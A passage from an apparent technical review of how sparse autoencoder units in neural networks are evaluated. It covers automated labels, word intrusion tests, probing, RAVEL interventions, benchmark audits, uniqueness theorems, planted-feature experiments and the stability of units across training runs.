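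The researchers had a language model describe each unit from the texts that activate it most, its vocabulary projection, and the tokens whose scores change most when the unit is held at a high value on random prompts. They then tested the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a second model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated the unit more on average than the other five. In the output test, the researchers amplified the unit while the model wrote, did the same with two random units, and asked a judge model which of the three sets of text fit the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

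Descriptions based on top examples usually did better on the input test, and those based on outputs usually did better on the output test. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared two descriptions of each of 100 SAE units by hand, one from top examples and one from the vocabulary projection. All of these descriptions had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41% of the units. For 23% they described complementary aspects of the unit, for another 23% the projection gave a more general concept, and for 13% they had no clear relation. A description can therefore pass both tests and still leave out much of what a unit does.

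Output-based descriptions also help with dead units, which have no top examples to read. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts from such descriptions and activated 62% of a sample of dead residual-stream units and 9% of dead MLP units. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker followed by a single token. Because these prompts are so unlike ordinary text, they show that a unit can be active but not whether it has a role in normal use.

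### Top examples and the word intrusion test

The weakest check is to see whether a unit's top examples have something in common. People can see patterns that aren't there, and the top examples may not represent the rest. Even Bricken and colleagues' Arabic unit was less specific when it was weakly active.

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) studied topic models, which describe documents as mixtures of word lists called topics. It tested whether topics were meaningful by giving people a task they could fail, rather than relying on impressions. Models that predicted new text better sometimes had less meaningful topics.

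*Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012) applied the test to word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the contexts it occurs in. The paper's method, NNSE, is Hoyer's non-negative sparse coding with a signed dictionary, so it is close to semi-NMF with an L1 penalty. The paper compared NNSE with singular value decomposition (SVD), which is nearly the same as PCA. The SVD vectors placed "pear" close to "mango" and "plum", but the SVD unit with the largest weight for "pear" had the top words "action", "records", "government", "record" and "search".

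To test a unit, they took its five top words and added an intruder, a word from the bottom half of the unit's ranking that was in the top tenth of some other unit's. They then shuffled the six words. One list was:

bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet

The intruder is "quickly", because the other words all name things found in a house. Three paid workers judged each list, and the majority answer counted. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

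| Number of units | NNSE | SVD |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 44% |
| 300 | 92% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 28% |

At their best settings, the two methods predicted the brain activity of nine people thinking about 60 everyday objects almost equally well, so NNSE's advantage in readability did not come from capturing more information about the words. As with the rotated dictionaries in the Background section, two sets of units can carry much the same information and differ greatly in how readable they are.

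*SPINE* (2017), by Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, got a similar result with a sparse autoencoder, six years before researchers applied SAEs to language models in earnest. The autoencoder turned 300-dimensional word vectors into 1,000 non-negative units. Each list had a unit's four top words and an intruder, so guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time. The original coordinates of two widely used sets of word vectors, GloVe and word2vec, scored 23% and 26%. SPINE scored 68% and 75%, and an earlier sparse coding method by Manaal Faruqui and colleagues scored 28% and 42%. The comparison with sparse coding was somewhat unfair, because SPINE was tuned on an automatic measure of how well top words fit together, while Faruqui and colleagues had tuned their method on word similarity. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) describes the intruder test as the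 standard evaluation and finds SPINE about level with a method based on networks of words.

Word intrusion shows that a unit's top words belong together, but it doesn't test the lower-ranked words. The intruder can also be too easy to spot. "Quickly" is the only adverb in its list, so a unit with five unrelated nouns might have passed too.

### Automated labels

Writing word puzzles for millions of units is impractical, so language models now do most of the labelling. In *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, a model reads passages that activate a unit and writes a short description. It then reads a new mix of random passages and passages that activate the unit at various strengths, uses the description to predict which ones activate it, and is scored on accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues had earlier used a more demanding version, in which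 the model predicted how active the unit would be.

A high score means that the label predicts roughly when the unit is active. A label that is too broad can still score well against random passages, because few of them fit it. For example, if a unit is active on an arbitrary half of all legal text, the label "legal text" will separate most of its active passages from random ones.

A unit's label can also hide gaps in what the unit detects. One common cause is feature absorption, in which a specialised unit takes over some of a general unit's cases. Matryoshka SAEs are meant to discourage this. An SAE has a lower sparsity penalty if a pig activates only the "pig" unit and not the "mammal" unit as well, so the "mammal" unit comes to mean "mammals except pigs". Karvonen and colleagues describe a hypothetical unit that is active on all words starting with S except an arbitrary 5%. Its top examples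 would look perfect and its label would score well despite the missing words.

Shafran and colleagues use a graded score. A language model writes five sentences that express the concept in a unit's label and five neutral ones. For each sentence, they compute the cosine similarity between the unit's vector and the activations at every token, and keep the largest value. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The concept detection score is

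log(mean for the concept sentences / mean for the neutral sentences)

and any positive score means that the unit responds more to its concept.

The rotated unit "sport plus politics" from the Background section has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a sentence purely about sport. If a model labels this unit "sport", and the neutral sentences, which are about neither topic, average 0.1, the score is log(0.71 / 0.1) = 1.96. The correct sport unit would score log(1 / 0.1) = 2.30. The mixed unit passes easily because none of the neutral sentences is about politics. The score also depends only on the ratio, so a unit with averages of 0.071 and 0.01 would get the same 1.96 even though it barely responds to either set of sentences.

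### Probes

Sparse probing starts with a concept the researcher has chosen, such as whether a text is in French, while the other checks start with a unit and test whether a description fits it. Using labelled examples, the researcher finds the k units whose average activity differs most between French and other texts, trains a simple classifier on those units alone, and measures its accuracy on new texts. High accuracy with k = 1 means a single unit carries most of the information needed to recognise the concept.

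A unit that identifies a concept well may still represent something else. For example, a unit for the French word "le" could identify French text almost perfectly. The classifier also sets its own threshold, so weak activity on a lot of unrelated text doesn't lower the unit's score.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether different units represent different concepts. The researcher trains one classifier for each of, say, four professions, then finds the N units that most affect the nurse classifier and sets them to zero. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop in the other three. If the nurse classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 0.15.

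A related test, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts by training a classifier to recognise a profession from deliberately biased texts. If all the doctors are men and everyone else is a woman, for example, the classifier can rely on gender instead of profession. The researcher then sets the N units most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the accuracy lost to the bias this recovers on balanced data.

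TPP and SCR intervene on the units, which makes them stricter than sparse probing in principle. But the intervention only changes the input to a classifier that the researcher trained. The language model never runs on the altered activations, so a unit can do well on both tests even if the model doesn't use it.

### Changing what the model computes

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests units by changing their values while the model runs. Its data set covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. Suppose we have chosen units that may encode a city's continent. We give the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the values of those units with the values they take on a prompt about Tokyo. If the units encode the continent, the model should now answer "Asia". We then make the same replacement on the prompt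 "People in Paris speak", where the model should still answer "French".

The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, and the Isolation score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The final Disentangle score is the average of the two:

Disentangle = (Cause + Isolation) / 2

A replacement that changes nothing scores 0 for Cause and 1 for Isolation, while one that replaces every attribute of Paris with Tokyo's scores 1 for Cause and 0 for Isolation. Both average 0.5, so only scores well above 0.5 are evidence that the attributes have separate units. A perfect score may be impossible because a model may not store a city's country and continent separately.

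Because the new values come from a real sentence, each replaced unit takes a value that occurs naturally. A successful replacement is strong evidence that the model uses the information in the units, but only for the group as a whole. In SAEBench's version, a training procedure chooses which units to replace, so a group may score well even if no single unit in it means "continent". With SAEs, running the model on the reconstruction also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, which can change the answer.

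Steering tests a single direction. Shafran and colleagues amplify a unit while the model continues the words "I think that". A judge model then rates the text from 0 to 2 on both how well it expresses the unit's concept and how fluent it is. They combine the ratings with the harmonic mean, 2cf / (c + f), which is low if either rating is low. For example, ratings of 2 for concept and 0.5 for fluency give 0.8, whereas an ordinary average would give 1.25. They try seven strengths in both directions, with eight samples of each, and keep the best setting's result.

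A good steering score shows that adding the vector can make the model write about the concept, but not that the model normally uses the vector for this purpose. Near the end of the network, a vector that points towards the output weights for "war" will produce talk of war even if no ordinary text produces that vector. Steering often pushes activations to values that no real input produces, which the replacements in RAVEL are designed to avoid. Keeping the best of 14 settings also raises every unit's score, including those of units with little effect at most strengths.

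### Evidence from outside the model

The most convincing way to check a unit is to test a prediction about something that was not used to fit or label it. For example, after an RFN unit indicated micronuclei, researchers saw them under the microscope.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar use of SAEs in social science, where researchers look for concepts in news headlines that predict how many readers engage with them. The engagement figures come from readers, so they do not depend on how a language model rates the label. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to this kind of search than to detecting or steering a concept chosen beforehand, where simpler methods have often beaten them. An SAE supplies a list of candidate concepts without researchers having to specify them first, as they must for a classifier.

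A unit can still predict an outcome because it tracks something correlated with what its label describes. Some units will also pass by chance when many are tested. If none of 1,000 units had any relation to engagement, about 50 would pass a test at the usual 5% level, so the units that pass need testing again on new headlines. When the outcome concerns readers or cells, a successful prediction shows that the unit matches a feature of the data, but the language model may or may not use that feature.

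### An audit of the benchmarks

Developers of SAEs use several of these checks to decide which design is better. SAEBench combines them with measures of a whole dictionary, such as loss recovered, which shows how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

A reconstruction can be scored as (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀), where H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is its loss when the activations are set to zero. If these losses are 2, 2.4 and 10, the score is (2.4 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 0.95. Karvonen and colleagues consider good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient.

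In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of SAEBench's measures: TPP, SCR, automated labels, RAVEL, and two versions of sparse probing, one with 5 data sets and a newer one with 113.

Chanin first ran each measure five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. Scores from the newer sparse probing measure barely varied, so a difference of 0.008 between two SAEs would be meaningful. For automated labels, the threshold was 0.016. TPP with 10 units removed was much noisier, with an average score of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.010. By Chanin's formula, a meaningful difference between two SAEs on this measure would have to be about 0.04, which is more than the average score.

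The next experiment scored SAEs throughout training. With 500 units removed, TPP and SCR scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each, to test whether the measures could distinguish similar designs. Of 34 scores, only seven differed between variants by more than chance would explain. Four of those measured reconstruction, and the other three were two settings of the newer sparse probing and RAVEL's Disentangle score. For many of the rest, including several settings of TPP and SCR, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

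Chanin then used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features to test the measures on 35 SAEs with 4,096 units each. Because the true features are known, each SAE's dictionary columns can be matched to the true feature directions and the cosine similarities of the matched pairs averaged. A useful measure should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as this average. For sparse probing of single features, the rank correlation was 0.70 with one unit and 0.76 with four. For TPP with 10 units removed, it was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 units removed but −0.64 with 500, so worse SAEs tended to score higher at the second setting. Even with 10 units removed, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using TPP and SCR to evaluate SAEs.

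Another test from the audit complicates this advice. Chanin took a trained SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B and shuffled its decoder, so each unit kept its code but received another unit's dictionary vector. A second control had random weights and a threshold chosen to keep the usual number of units active.

| Measure | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, older version | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
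| Sparse probing, newer version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated labels | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP, 10 units removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, 10 units removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL, Disentangle score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing and automated labels could not detect the shuffling because they use only the codes. They can show that a unit is active at the right times, but they provide no evidence about its dictionary vector, which people use for steering. In the artificial data, sparse probing probably tracked dictionary quality because SAEs that learn good encoders usually learn good decoders too. The random SAE reached an accuracy of 0.74 even though its units had learned nothing, so absolute scores can be misleading. Other researchers have reported random baselines that match trained SAEs.

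TPP and SCR did detect the shuffling, but they are too erratic to rank similar SAEs. RAVEL's Disentangle score varied little between repeated runs and fell sharply when the decoder was wrong. However, it requires intervening on a real language model, so Chanin could not test it against known features, and SAEBench's version works only with Gemma 2 2B.

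## Do the methods recover the true features, and the same ones each time?

Many researchers have hoped that SAEs could list all the features in a model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that this hope assumes there is a single correct way to divide a network into features. A dictionary's good fit and readable units are evidence that it has found this division only if other dictionaries would fit worse or be harder to read. Some theorems give conditions under which only one dictionary fits. Researchers have also tested whether the methods recover known features planted in artificial data, and whether training from different random starts produces the same features.

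### Two exact factorisations of one table

If two articles contain only the words "goal" and "vote", with counts (2, 1) and (1, 2), the data table X has those counts as its rows. NMF with two units can factor X exactly as the identity matrix times X, where X is the dictionary and each article is its own topic. It can also factor X as X times the identity matrix, where the identity matrix is the dictionary, each word is a topic, and both articles mix the two. There are infinitely many other exact solutions. For example, with the topics (3, 1) and (1, 3), the article (2, 1) has the code (5/8, 1/8).

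This freedom can be seen by drawing each article as an arrow from the origin. The articles must lie between the two dictionary columns because the codes are non-negative, and the columns must lie between the two axes because the dictionary is non-negative. This leaves a gap on each side between the outermost article and the axis, and a column can point anywhere in its gap. If the data also included a pure sport article (3, 0) and a pure politics article (0, 3), there would be no gaps, and the columns would have to lie along the axes.

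More generally, an exact NMF is unique, up to order and scale, if every unit has a word that no other unit uses and an article that contains no other unit. Taking one such word and one such article for each unit gives a small table with a single nonzero entry in each row and column. Two non-negative square matrices can multiply to such a table only if both have that form. David Donoho and Victoria Stodden proved a related theorem for images in 2003. It requires separability, meaning that each part, in each position it can take, has a pixel that no other part uses. It also requires the collection to include every combination of positions.

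These conditions do not make the semi-NMF solution unique. Its columns can have negative entries, so they can always move further apart. For example, the columns (4, −1) and (−1, 4) reproduce the pure sport article (3, 0) with the code (0.8, 0.2), which is non-negative but mixes two units.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

The classical condition for recovering a sparse dictionary is low coherence, which Barez and colleagues explain as having columns close to perpendicular. Without it, two sparse codes can produce the same vector. If the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the vector (1, 1) can be written as either (1, 0) plus (0, 1) or about 1.41 times (0.71, 0.71). The features must also vary separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without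 further assumptions.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, works out what an ideal solver would learn. The analysis keeps an SAE's usual loss with the L1 penalty, but lets the codes take any non-negative values instead of computing them with an encoder. At a local minimum, no small change to the codes lowers the loss, and this limits which units can exist side by side. Take two units, A and B, whose columns are at an angle θ. Let z be B's weight on a data point and m its average weight, and suppose B is sometimes absent. Then −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of

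z/m − 1

on the data points where A is absent.

Suppose B is present with strength 1 on a fraction p of the data and never occurs with A. Where A is absent, z/m − 1 takes the values −1 and 1/p − 1. If p is at most one half, the range between them includes every possible cosine, so the two units can coexist whatever their directions. If instead A is "dog" and B is "labrador", B is absent wherever A is absent, so the only value is −1 and cos θ must be 1. An optimal dictionary can then contain both units only if they are identical.

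The solver would instead learn "labrador" and "dogs other than labradors", which never occur together. This is called feature absorption. If a network represents "dog" and "labrador" as two directions, even the best possible solution of the SAE's objective does not recover them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that changing the SAE's size or sparsity does not remove absorption either.

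A bigger dictionary can also move the solution further from the features. As in Hoyer's bars experiment, the penalty is lower when a combination of features has its own unit. Dorrell shows that, with enough columns, an optimal solution gives every data point its own unit, although data points that lie in the same direction from the offset can share one. In the two-article example, with columns of length 1, the total weight is 4.47 if each article is a topic and 6 if each word is, so the factorisation that memorises the data has the lower penalty.

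Dorrell checked the conditions on an SAE for GPT-2. None of 14 million pairs of units violated them on text like the SAE's training data, but some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, one unit that responded to stray spaces in prose responded to indentation in code, where it was active whenever another unit was. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, so meeting them shows only that the dictionary suits its training data.

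### Recovery theorems for SAEs

Other theorems show that an SAE can recover the features if a particular process generates the data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that the features are independent, equally common and mixed linearly. It counts recovery as complete if the codes are correct except for their order and some extra units that stay at zero. According to Dorrell's summary, its guarantee requires extreme sparsity and feature directions whose dot products are never positive. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can meet the second requirement, so the guarantee cannot cover a layer that holds many times more features than dimensions.

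*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows more features than dimensions. Its training method adjusts the encoder's thresholds so that groups of units are active at chosen frequencies, and the paper proves that, under its statistical model, a version with a single group recovers every feature. By contrast, the linear theorem that Shi and colleagues discuss requires equal numbers of features and dimensions, which excludes superposition.

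More data does not remove the need for such assumptions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares an SAE trained on all the available activations with one trained on a random fraction of them. It proves that the two dictionaries become the same as the data grow without limit. The proof requires that training reaches the optimum and that the optimum is unique. More data brings the measured loss closer to the true loss, but if several dictionaries minimise the true loss, the two SAEs can still learn different ones.

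Language models probably violate several of these conditions, because concepts form hierarchies and many tend to occur together. Barez and colleagues think high coherence is likely unavoidable in language model activations, and they advise researchers to describe SAE units as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features. They also describe recent work that fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE while keeping the dictionary columns perpendicular. This makes the features easier to recover, but it changes the network researchers wanted to understand.

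### A test with 3,200 planted features

A method can work in practice even when a theorem's assumptions fail, so SAEs are worth testing on data with known features. RFNs had recovered planted biclusters when given 13 units for ten patterns. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave SAEs a harder problem. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They matched each SAE's settings to the data, with 3,200 units and a target of 20 active ones. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some dictionary column was above 0.8.

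When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, although these three SAEs each explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it fixes the number of active units on every data point, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

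They then gave the features realistic frequencies, ranging from about 6% of the data points down to three in a million. TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the other three SAEs recovered 7% to 9%, while all four explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. On SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions. With 100 active units, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its best match was 0.83 for TopK, 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka, even though the Matryoshka SAE explained 84% of the variance.

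The recovery percentages give equal weight to every feature, whether it appears constantly or three times in a million. The frequency distribution implies that the most common 9% of the features supply about 59% of the signal, and the most common 43% supply about 99%. TopK therefore missed very little of the signal. This is reassuring if the goal is to learn what a network usually represents, but not if the goal is to find a rare and dangerous feature.

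The test is also hard. For K = 20 features out of N = 3,200, the quantity K log(N/K) from compressed sensing is about 102, roughly the number of dimensions available. Language model layers have thousands of dimensions, which may leave more room. But Korznikov and colleagues made the features independent, which should have made them easier to find than the features of a real network.

### SAEs with frozen random weights

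Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different test on real activations. They trained three restricted versions of an SAE on Gemma 2 2B. The "frozen decoder" version keeps its dictionary columns at random values, so only the encoder learns. The "frozen encoder" version keeps its encoder directions at random values and learns only the thresholds and the decoder. The "soft-frozen decoder" version trains everything, but each dictionary column must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

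The best handicapped version on each measure scored close to a fully trained SAE: 0.87 against 0.90 on automated labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one unit, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be edited without changing others. The individual results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active units are more mixed.

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
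|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

One reply is that when the encoder or decoder is frozen, the other is still trained. This explains the frozen decoder's probing score well, because probing uses only the codes, which the encoder was free to learn. RAVEL does depend on the decoder, and the frozen decoder scored 0.554 on it. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, so random directions kept only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage over that baseline. Freezing the encoder does affect the codes, and it lowered the probing score from 0.721 to 0.638, where guessing scores 0.5. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's units had labels that scored above 0.7.

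The statistical tests also favour full training more strongly than the headline scores do. Across three layers of two models, Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons on each measure, with three training runs per version. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 on probing and 20 on RAVEL. On two of the three layers, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on RAVEL, so RAVEL could hardly have distinguished a good dictionary from a bad one there.

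Another reply is that a column can still learn a lot under a cosine limit of 0.8. It can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong alignment. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen column being able to match a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a column can be useful without matching a feature exactly.

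Their own experiment with stricter limits supports this reply. At a limit of 0.95, a column can have a cosine similarity of at most 0.31 with any direction perpendicular to its starting value. The RAVEL score was still 0.681, compared with 0.562 for fully frozen columns with the same kind of random initialization. Letting the columns move this little closed about three-quarters of the gap to the fully trained SAE. The soft-frozen decoder does well because of the little it learns, so it is a poor example of a random baseline.

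The study's main conclusion holds despite both replies. A dictionary whose columns all point almost exactly in random directions can score within 0.04 of a trained one on RAVEL, so a good score does not show that individual columns point along features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

### Agreement between training runs

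A frozen random dictionary would not give the same features each time, because a second run with different random values would produce unrelated directions. Paulo and Belrose tested whether ordinary SAEs learn the same features from different initial weights. They trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 units, on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They then matched the units one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a unit as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

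Only 42% of the units were shared between training runs, and 30% for an SAE with 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B. In a larger comparison of nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical SAE's units had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Agreement fell with more units or more active units per token, and rose with longer training.

Some of the unshared units were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its automated label scored 0.87, yet its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was just 0.10. A single SAE therefore lacks interpretable units that another run would have learned. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE units are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

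Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the problem in more detail by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each unit, they counted how many other SAEs had a column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a unit stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. The type of SAE made a large difference:

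| SAE | Average active units | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |

Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK units were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Removing unstable units harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable units to allow for their lower frequency. Labels for unstable units mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable units, whose labels more often described phrases and broader meanings.

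The instability seems to be partly the old rotation problem. The individual unstable columns changed between runs, but they spanned the same set of directions, as if each run had used different axes within the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 planted features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The learned units for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, because many sets of directions in the plane fit the data almost equally well.

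The same study shows that readable labels are not enough to establish that an SAE has found features the model learned. When the researchers trained SAEs on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights, automated labels could still score highly, but the share of stable units fell sharply.

Agreement also depends on the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with an SAE trained on 500 million. Under a strict matching rule like Paulo and Belrose's, the share of BatchTopK units that matched rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction and sparse probing were close to the full-data level much earlier. Two of the paper's three example matches have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. A shared start would make the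 low agreement more striking.

### Predicting which units are stable

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable units takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict them from a single run. They used TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M and called a unit stable if it reappeared in each of two other runs. With 64 active units per token, 64% of the units were stable. With 256, only 3% were, partly because most units were rarely active.

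The best single predictor of a unit's stability was crowding, the average cosine similarity between the unit's column and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable unit, the stable unit is more crowded 82% of the time. Predicting from how often each unit is active is correct only 61% of the time, and combining six statistics raises the figure to 87%.

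Lim and colleagues had expected units in crowded regions to be less stable, since crowding should leave more freedom to rotate, but they were more stable. The matched units were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best matches had correlations near zero. This suggests that crowded units were not being matched to neighbours of their true counterparts. Perhaps crowded regions contain important concepts that many units represent in every run. The six statistics also predicted stability well on larger Pythia models, but less well on GPT-2.

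A unit can appear in every run without matching a true feature. PCA returns the same components every time, and in the example of the four newspaper articles they were the wrong ones. Absorption could be just as repeatable, because the loss rewards it in every run. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how similarity across runs relates to similarity to true features, using artificial data with 512 known features in 256 dimensions. The more similar a unit was to its counterpart in another run, the closer it tended to be to a true feature, with a correlation of 0.63. A small group of rarely active units were similar across runs but did not resemble any true feature.

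### Making the runs agree

Marks and colleagues base a remedy on this correlation. They train several SAEs side by side, add a penalty when the dictionaries differ, and restart any SAE that has too many inactive units early on. On the artificial data, this recovered more of the true features. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pool the columns of many finished SAEs, remove near-duplicates, and build a new SAE from the columns that reappear most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable units.

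Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, borrow a constraint from older factor models. In an archetypal SAE, every dictionary column must be a weighted average of data points, as in Ding and colleagues' convex-NMF. This keeps the columns inside the region that the data occupy, whereas an ordinary SAE can place them anywhere. Averaging over hundreds of millions of data points is impractical, so Fel and colleagues first summarise the data by 32,000 cluster centres:

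D = AC + Λ

The rows of D are the dictionary vectors, the rows of C are the cluster centres, and A contains the averaging weights. Λ is a small correction that lets each vector move outside the region. Versions with this correction are called relaxed archetypal SAEs.

Fel and colleagues tested the methods on image networks, and the table gives the results for one, DINOv2. Agreement is the average cosine similarity of matched dictionary columns across four runs. The table's last column comes from a separate test on artificial collages of four objects each, with one dictionary unit for each kind of object. It shows how accurately the best unit for each object indicated whether that object was present.

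| Method | Variance explained | Agreement between runs | Accuracy on planted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 84% | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| TopK SAE | 90% | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Convex-NMF | 55% | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| ICA | – | – | 0.81 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89% | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE agreed across runs about as well as the factor models and reconstructed about as well as the TopK SAE. However, some of the agreement may come from how the runs were initialized. The published pseudocode uses cluster centres rather than random vectors as the initial dictionary, so if all four runs used the same centres, they also started from the same dictionary.

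Semi-NMF depended much less on its starting point than the ordinary SAEs did, even with an overcomplete dictionary of 2,000 units. This fits the finding by Lu, Monsoor and colleagues that different starting points for NMF seldom lead to truly different minima, although stopping a run early can still change the units. But semi-NMF's consistency came with much worse reconstruction, and its dictionary contained pairs of nearly identical columns.

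ICA's axes should not depend on the starting point if its assumptions hold. But its algorithms search step by step and can stop at different solutions. If two factors are close to Gaussian, different runs or samples can also give different axes. Fel and colleagues did not measure how closely ICA's results agree between runs.

The scores on planted objects are less impressive than they look, because a unit that always indicates "absent" is often right. If a collage contains four of 20 possible objects, such a unit is right 80% of the time, and with nine possible objects it is right 56% of the time. Semi-NMF, ICA and the ordinary SAEs were therefore fairly close to guessing on the data sets with the most objects. Convex-NMF had the highest agreement between runs of any method, at 0.933, but the lowest accuracy in the table. It has the same averaging constraint as the archetypal SAE, so that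 constraint alone cannot explain why the archetypal SAE did so well.

Fel and colleagues also compared the dictionaries with the weights that an image classifier's last layer uses to recognise each class, which are directions the network definitely uses. For ConvNeXt, with dictionaries of about 32,000 units, the average cosine similarity between a class direction and the nearest dictionary column was 0.17 for the TopK SAE and 0.56 for the best relaxed archetypal SAE. The comparison probably favours the archetypal SAE, because an average of activations from similar images is likely to point towards their class.

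## Tests in language models: semi-NMF and ICA against sparse autoencoders

In Fel and colleagues' experiments on image networks, semi-NMF found nearly the same dictionary on every run but reconstructed the activations much less accurately than an SAE. How much that matters depends on what the units are for. Discovering that a layer represents days of the week, or making a model talk about them, doesn't require accurate reconstruction. Some researchers therefore think that a few hundred or a few thousand units, fitted to a small sample of text with little compute, can serve many of the purposes for which others train far larger dictionaries. But a small dictionary must merge or omit most of the rare and specific features that make SAEs attractive.

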